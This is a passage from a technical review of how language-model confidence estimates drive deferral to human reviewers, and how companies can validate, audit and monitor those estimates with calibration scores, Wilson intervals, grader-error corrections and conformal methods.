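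A system that decides when to call a clinician can also miss the cases that need one most. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the consumer service ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6 percent of true emergencies. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) avoided that risk by having people monitor all 100 conversations between patients and the AI in real time. They never had to stop a conversation, but monitoring every one saves no staff time.

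### Declining to answer

A model can start the handover by declining to answer. How often it should decline depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts those stakes in the prompt as a scoring rule. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gains 0.4 for "I don't know". If its answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. The model should therefore answer only if 2p − 1 is more than 0.4, which means p is above 0.7. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists principles such as honesty and humility. The method involves no training, so the points appear only as text in the prompt.

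To test whether a model declines the right questions, Zong and colleagues then make it guess on those it declined. They add the share of its wrong answers that it withheld to the share of its right answers that it gave, and subtract 1. A model that declines at random scores 0, and one that declines exactly the questions it would get wrong scores 1. Averaged over three models on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, I-CALM scored 28.7 percent higher than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions.

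GPT-5 mini was the exception. The last column of the next table applies the announced points to each method's published results, although only the I-CALM prompt mentioned those points.

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
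| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Declining everything | 0% | – | 0.40 |

With I-CALM, the model would have scored higher by declining every question. It should have answered only when it had at least a 70 percent chance of being right, but its answers were right 64.5 percent of the time. Announcing the stakes changed how often it answered but did not correct its overconfidence. The plain instruction did better here, but made Llama 3 8B decline almost everything. Kumaran and colleagues also found that changing the confidence threshold in the prompt changes how often models decline. A developer should therefore choose the wording by testing it on the model, as with any other threshold.

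### Unclear questions and difficult ones

When a model only says "I don't know", people can't tell what help it needs. Suppose a tenant asks whether a late fee is lawful but leaves out the terms of the lease. A lawyer couldn't answer either, so p and q are both low. Referring the question to the lawyer would waste the lawyer's time, but asking the tenant for the terms could raise both. If the tenant has provided the terms but the law is difficult, the model should refer the question to the lawyer.

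Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, say that the question lacked information, or say that the answer was beyond its abilities. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognizing questions that lacked information and 29.0 at recognizing its own limits. Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0.

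Ren and colleagues describe the scores for unclear questions as reasonable, but a model that called every question unclear would score 67. The scores for recognizing limits count every wrong answer as a failure, so a low score may mean that the model guessed, rather than that it wrongly called the question unclear. Reasoning did not reliably help. On mathematics, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version, but it scored 0 for recognizing its limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8. Training on rewritten mathematics problems improved two small models, including on factual questions. Until a model passes such a test on a company's own queries, a person or a separate check should decide where a declined query goes.

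### How people judge a model unaided

Without an estimate, people decide what to delegate by extrapolating from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Each participant estimated a model's chance of answering one question correctly, saw how it answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate. When people did revise, they often relied on similarities between questions that don't hold for language models. For example, people became more confident in Llama 2 70B after it correctly tracked each player's position in a story about a soccer match, but it then failed an almost identical question.

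Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to imitate these revisions and used it to simulate how people would judge eight language models. They conclude that larger models do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them too widely. At the strictest setting, GPT-4 had the lowest score of the eight, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the highest, 0.392. That difference could be due to chance in a sample of 500 question pairs. The scores themselves are more worrying. At this setting they depend almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, and they imply that people would give each model a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly.

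Explanations can lead people to trust a model's answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated accuracy, and their estimates separated right from wrong answers less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

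A model's success rate when it works alone can also be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, people who consulted language models chose the right course of care in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, no better than the control group. Standard medical benchmarks did not predict these failures.

### Whether showing the estimate helps

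Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording of the explanations, using three levels of certainty and three lengths. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the probability that an answer was correct more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that showing people the model's confidence improves their judgement, but weaker evidence about their decisions, because participants only estimated probabilities and didn't have to weigh the harm from an error against the expense of paying a colleague.

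The deferral costs show what a display would have to achieve. Suppose the model has p = 0.95 on half of the tasks and p = 0.6 on the other half. The average cost per task is then:

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer | $11.25 |
| Defer every task | $7.50 |
| Follow a calibrated estimate | $5.00 |
| Follow an estimate that shows 0.9 for the harder half | $11.25 |

A calibrated display saves $2.50 per task compared with having people do all the work. The inflated display leads people to accept every answer, so an office that had been doing all the work itself would lose $3.75 per task by trusting it. A company could test a display by showing it to a randomly chosen half of its staff and comparing the total cost of errors and time between the two groups. Measuring whether staff like or trust the display would not show whether it saves money.

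### Over-reliance, hard cases and responsibility

People may stop checking once they see a high score or a finished answer, a tendency known as automation bias. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of doctors working with AI, discusses it as a challenge for designers. Automation bias also lowers the value of deferral. If reviewers accept the model's answer unread in 30 percent of cases where p is 0.6, their success rate falls from 95 to 84.5 percent, and the cost of deferral rises from $7.50 to $12.75. CoDoC avoids this by sending deferred images through the usual clinical process without the AI's opinion. If reviewers must see the model's answer, the company should measure q with the answer shown.

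Reviewers who get only the cases that are hard for a model may also do worse than their past success rate. If they get 85 percent of such cases right instead of 95, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75. They also never see the easy cases, where an unexpected error would go unnoticed. Mixing in a random sample can help catch such errors. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) did this for data taken from clinical trial documents. Reviewers confirmed the model's answers on 35 of its 40 least confident items and on all 24 random ones. The result for the random sample is reassuring, but 24 items are too few to rule out an error rate of 10 percent. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to calculate the number of human ratings a study needs and recommends collecting more of them where the model's ratings are less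 predictable.

Responsibility is harder to settle with a formula. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived legal requirements that would have barred the pilot, and that the federal drug regulator signalled it would not intervene. Portugal treated the AI's output as a recommendation and left reviewers accountable. That rule is clear in principle, but it makes officials accountable for checks the software encouraged them to skip. *Accountability for large language models in health care* calls it unsafe to assume that human oversight makes up for thin evidence, and counts only 19 prospective randomized trials among 1,048 studies that used real patient data.

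Whoever sets the threshold decides how many errors to accept in exchange for less work, so it seems fairer to hold that person or organization, rather than the reviewer, responsible for the errors the threshold lets through. The reviewer can reasonably answer for the cases that reach them. Setting the threshold very high can also do harm by causing needless deferral. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns that a system that defers too readily can withhold sound recommendations and delay care.

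## Testing whether the estimates can be trusted in use

A deferral threshold of 0.85 works as intended only if tasks given a confidence of 0.85 succeed about 85 percent of the time. Published results can't show whether this is true for a particular company, because success rates depend on its tasks, prompts and grading as well as on the model. The company has to test the estimates on its own work, and again when any of these change.

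### A validation procedure

A company that wants to use success estimates for its legal queries could test them as follows:

1. Write down what the test covers: which queries count as legal, the model version and its settings, the prompt, the tools the model can use and the grading rules.
2. Draw queries at random from recent work and divide them into two sets. Use one to fit any probe, assessor or recalibration, and hold out the other for the test. Keep queries about the same contract in the same set.
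3. Record the confidence for each test query before the model answers, then sample one or more answers.
4. Have someone grade the answers without seeing the confidence.
5. Compare the Brier score of the estimates with the scores of two simple rivals. One is a constant forecast of the success rate in the first set. The other uses an obvious sign of difficulty, such as the query's topic or length.
6. Report calibration and discrimination with 95 percent intervals, for all the queries together and for each group that matters.

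Estimates that can't beat the constant forecast are no help in choosing between queries. If they beat the constant forecast but not the one based on length, the company could use length instead. Next month's queries can serve as a second test, like the unfamiliar questions that Pacchiardi and colleagues used.

A company that recalibrates its estimates must decide whether the new version is better. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, decide this with a rule that works like a series of bets on a further set of graded questions. The stake starts at 1, grows on questions where the new confidence has the smaller squared error, and shrinks where it has the larger. The company adopts the recalibration only if the stake finishes at 20 or more. If the recalibration doesn't help, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance of adopting it is at most 1 in 20. In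 47,400 replayed tests, this rule adopted an improvement 43 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an older rule with the same 1 in 20 limit.

### How many answers each question needs

The 95 percent margin of error for a success rate measured on n answers is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Answers | Margin at p = 0.5 | Margin at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
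| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Estimating the success rate on one question to within 10 percentage points may take 100 answers. Testing an estimation method usually takes fewer answers per question, because the errors partly cancel across questions. Yang and colleagues sampled 200 answers per question and rescored their methods on random subsets of those answers. For most combinations of model and dataset, the Brier scores and the ranking of methods were stable with 100 answers per question, and often with fewer.

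Sampling only a few answers per question inflates the Brier score, but the correction described earlier removes the excess. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 and the model gets seven of ten answers right. The squared difference is 0.04, and subtracting 0.7 × 0.3 / 9, or 0.023, leaves 0.017. With a confidence of 0.7, the same answers would give −0.023. A real squared error can't be negative, but the corrected values are right on average over many questions. The correction subtracts the same amount from every method's score, so it doesn't change which method scores best.

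One answer per question is enough to compare methods, but not to measure the capability loss. Dey and colleagues point out that answers to the same prompt often share mistakes, so confidence intervals should treat all the answers to a question as one unit. Otherwise, ten answers to each of 100 questions would be counted as 1,000 independent results.

### What each score misses

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator groups the confidences. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU differed by up to about 13 percent between 10 groups and 20. The model mostly states a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving one boundary can put many predictions in a different group. Giving each stated value its own group would avoid this. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that, on easy questions,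 ECE can also be low for a model that always states the same high confidence. AUROC detects that problem, but it can't detect when every confidence is too high.

Good overall scores can also hide a group of tasks that the model handles badly, as Li and colleagues found with virology questions. Dey and colleagues give an extreme example in which every answer gets a confidence of 0.8 and 80 percent are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every failure. If the original confidence was 0.9, recalibrating it to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Adjusting the number further can't lower the score, because the confidence doesn't distinguish time conversions from other questions.

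Comparing average confidence with the success rate for each type of question would reveal this problem as an 80-point gap on time conversions. Dey and colleagues developed a statistical test that searches for such patterns across many features of the questions. Both methods can find only the patterns that the chosen question types or features describe.

None of these scores shows how many decisions a small change in confidence will affect. In one experiment by Dey and colleagues, recalibration lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With an acceptance threshold of 0.9, the share of answers accepted fell from 73 percent to zero. A company should therefore also work out what its decisions would have cost on the test queries.

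### An audit of 200 tasks

Suppose the company randomly selects 200 tasks that had a confidence of 0.9, checks the model's answers and finds 168 of them right. That is 84 percent, and the Wilson interval shows whether bad luck could explain the shortfall. With p̂ as the observed share and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 168 out of 200, the interval runs from 78 to 88 percent. It excludes 90 percent, so the estimate is too high.

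The more familiar interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples. If all 20 answers are right, it has zero width at 100 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and a comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours them for right-or-wrong results. Even the Wilson interval is wide when the audit is small. With 17 right answers out of 20, it runs from 64 to 95 percent, so a true rate of 90 percent would remain plausible.

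The audit of 200 shows that the confidence is too high, but not whether the company should defer these tasks, because the interval includes the 0.85 threshold from the deferral example. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.84 from 0.85 would take more than 5,000 checks. That would hardly be worthwhile, because at 0.84 the model's errors cost an average of $8.00 per task, only 50 cents more than handing the task to a person.

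A company that audits ten confidence levels should also expect some false alarms. Even if every estimate is right, at least one of ten independent 95 percent intervals will miss the true rate about 40 percent of the time.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The 84 percent is the share of answers the grader accepted, and the share that were right may be different. Many companies use a language model as the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for its mistakes with a sample of answers that people have also graded. The sample gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Then

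true rate = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader in the audit accepts 95 percent of right answers and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones. The corrected success rate is (0.84 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 87 percent. The same correction changes the interval to 80 to 92 percent, which includes 90, so the grader's mistakes could explain the whole discrepancy. The full interval is even wider because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates.

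*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one correction to two models can make the comparison between them less accurate. Suppose the same grader rejects only 70 percent of a second model's wrong answers because they are more persuasive. If the first model is right 80 percent of the time and the second 78 percent, the grader will accept 78 percent of the first model's answers and 81 percent of the second's. Using the first model's correction for both gives estimates of 80 and 83 percent, so the worse model appears better. Fiedler found such a reversal in real results on the MMLU-Pro exam.

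These corrections assume that the people who graded the sample were right. If they used a faulty answer key, the corrections will reproduce the key's errors. Rabanser and colleagues could leave out the 24 faulty tasks in τ-bench only because another team had already inspected them.

### Questions the model has already seen

A company without many graded queries might use a public benchmark instead, but the model may have seen the questions in training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of training text and found 27.7 percent of MMLU's questions and 32.6 percent of ARC-Challenge's in one of them. If a model has memorized the answers to 30 percent of a benchmark and has a success rate of 60 percent on the rest, its measured success rate will be 72 percent, and confidences recalibrated on that benchmark will be about 12 points too high on new questions.

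Training on benchmark questions raises scores by amounts that vary too much for a standard correction. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained on three copies of six benchmarks, along with other material, scored 53.3 percent on average, compared with 42.5 percent for a version trained without the benchmarks. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive exposure to benchmark questions raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 points for one model and 54.7 for another.

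Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recalled the answer from memory. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for 8,261 responses to questions that a model could answer from memorized US actuarial data. Only 4,188 showed no evidence of recall, but the study's main findings held for these too. Because a model can recall an answer without mentioning it, recent private queries are a safer test.

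### Outcomes that nobody sees

In daily use, a company learns the results of only some tasks. If it hands a query to a lawyer, it doesn't find out whether the model would have answered correctly. If it accepts the model's answer, that answer might go unchecked unless the customer complains. Success rates calculated from the available results can therefore be badly wrong.

Random audits solve this problem. The company picks tasks at random from every level of confidence, has the model attempt them all, including those a person is handling, and checks the answers. Because the selection is random, the checked tasks should resemble the rest.

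The lottery doesn't have to give every task the same chance, as long as the company corrects for the difference. Suppose it checks all 200 low-confidence tasks and a random tenth of the 800 high-confidence ones. The model is right on 100 of the 200 and on 72 of the 80. That is 61 percent of the checked tasks, which underestimates the model's overall success rate because the company checked a larger share of the low-confidence tasks. To correct for this, the company weights each result by 1 divided by the task's chance of selection, so each of the 80 counts as ten tasks. The estimate is then (100 + 72 × 10) / 1,000, or 82 percent.

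Weighting works only if every task had some chance of being selected and the company knows that chance. Very small chances make the estimate noisy, since one mistake on a task with a 1 percent chance of selection counts as 100 mistakes. If staff check whatever looks suspicious and don't record why, the company can't calculate the weights.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends random audits for a similar decision. Some software teams release a change without a live experiment if it does well enough in automated tests. Teams can't tell from the releases that skip the experiment whether this rule is safe, so the paper proposes running the experiment on a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise skip it.

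For data labelled by an AI system, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends checking the records that the system did not flag, which many audits skip, because the missed cases are among them. It also advises hiding the outcome under study from the checker. For example, a person deciding whether a job advertisement offers remote work might be more inclined to say yes if they can see that the pay is high.

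### Guarantees that don't depend on good estimates

Conformal methods use graded examples to provide a guarantee that holds even if the model's confidences are poor. Suppose a model gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. The company takes 99 graded questions and gives each right answer a score, which is higher when the model gave that answer a lower probability. It uses the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new question, it keeps every option that scores at or below the cutoff.

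This set has at least a 90 percent chance of including the right answer if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer.

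Related methods apply to other decisions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes how to choose a confidence threshold that limits the share of errors among accepted answers. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses a similar method that can limit other average losses, such as the rate of safety violations or excess cost.

The guarantee can hold even when the result isn't useful. If a model's probabilities contain little information, the method reaches 90 percent coverage by keeping nearly every option. The guarantee also applies to the average over all questions, not to each kind separately. If billing queries outnumber legal ones two to one, coverage of 97 percent on billing queries and 76 percent on legal ones still averages 90 percent. If the ratio reverses, overall coverage drops to 83 percent.

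*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested such a change by shifting the mix towards harder questions. A single threshold exceeded its error limit in 31 to 39 percent of trials, while separate thresholds for each group stayed at or near the limit. The separate thresholds were also much stricter. In another of the paper's experiments, setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty cut the share of questions the model answered from 85 to 48 percent.

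### Changes to the model

An update can also break the guarantee, and providers don't always announce updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. All but three of these changes were to models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 services.

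At GPT-4.1's prices, this check would cost about 14 cents a year. It works only if the provider returns token probabilities, which 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter did. It doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes also make a published evaluation a less reliable guide to the system customers use.

Once a company learns of an update, it can rerun its own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic tests that block a new version until it meets set standards, though this helps only if the old version is still available. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set that reflects changes in the work. It measures drift as the share of requests on which the system's action changes, for example from answering to deferring. This measure can miss a right answer that becomes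 wrong, so the company also has to grade the answers. Because sampling alone can change some actions, the company should first run the old version twice and measure how much the results differ.

### How fast calibration decays

Calibration can deteriorate badly while accuracy falls only a little. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained five small open models on one task after another, without updating the conformal cutoffs they had set for 90 percent coverage. Over seven task sequences, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. On one sequence, Llama-3 8B lost 31 points of coverage but only 3 points of accuracy.

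The most dramatic case is less convincing. A single round of training on an unrelated task cut Pythia-1.4B's coverage on a language-inference test from 87 to 34 percent, while its accuracy changed by only two points. But its accuracy started at 30 percent, about chance for three options, so it had little room to fall. The results for Llama are better evidence that a company can't detect this problem by monitoring accuracy alone.

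Other changes have harmed calibration less. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) took a method based on agreement between answers and tested it in languages it had not been calibrated on. Its average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' token probabilities. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, applied predictors of success and failure to coding agents that were missing from the predictors' training data. The errors generally did not differ widely between agents, but there were two exceptions that an average over many agents would have hidden. Confidence that GPT-5 mini would succeed was about 14 points too high, and confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail was about 11 points too high. A second benchmark did not confirm either error, so both may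 be specific to the first set of tasks.

Repairing the estimates can take little data. On the hardest sequence for Llama-3 8B, Shihab and colleagues reduced the loss of coverage from 33.1 points to 1.8 by setting a new cutoff for each task from 200 graded examples. A single new cutoff for all the tasks left a loss of 5.6 points. The examples have to come from the model's current work, and a company that runs random audits will already be collecting them.
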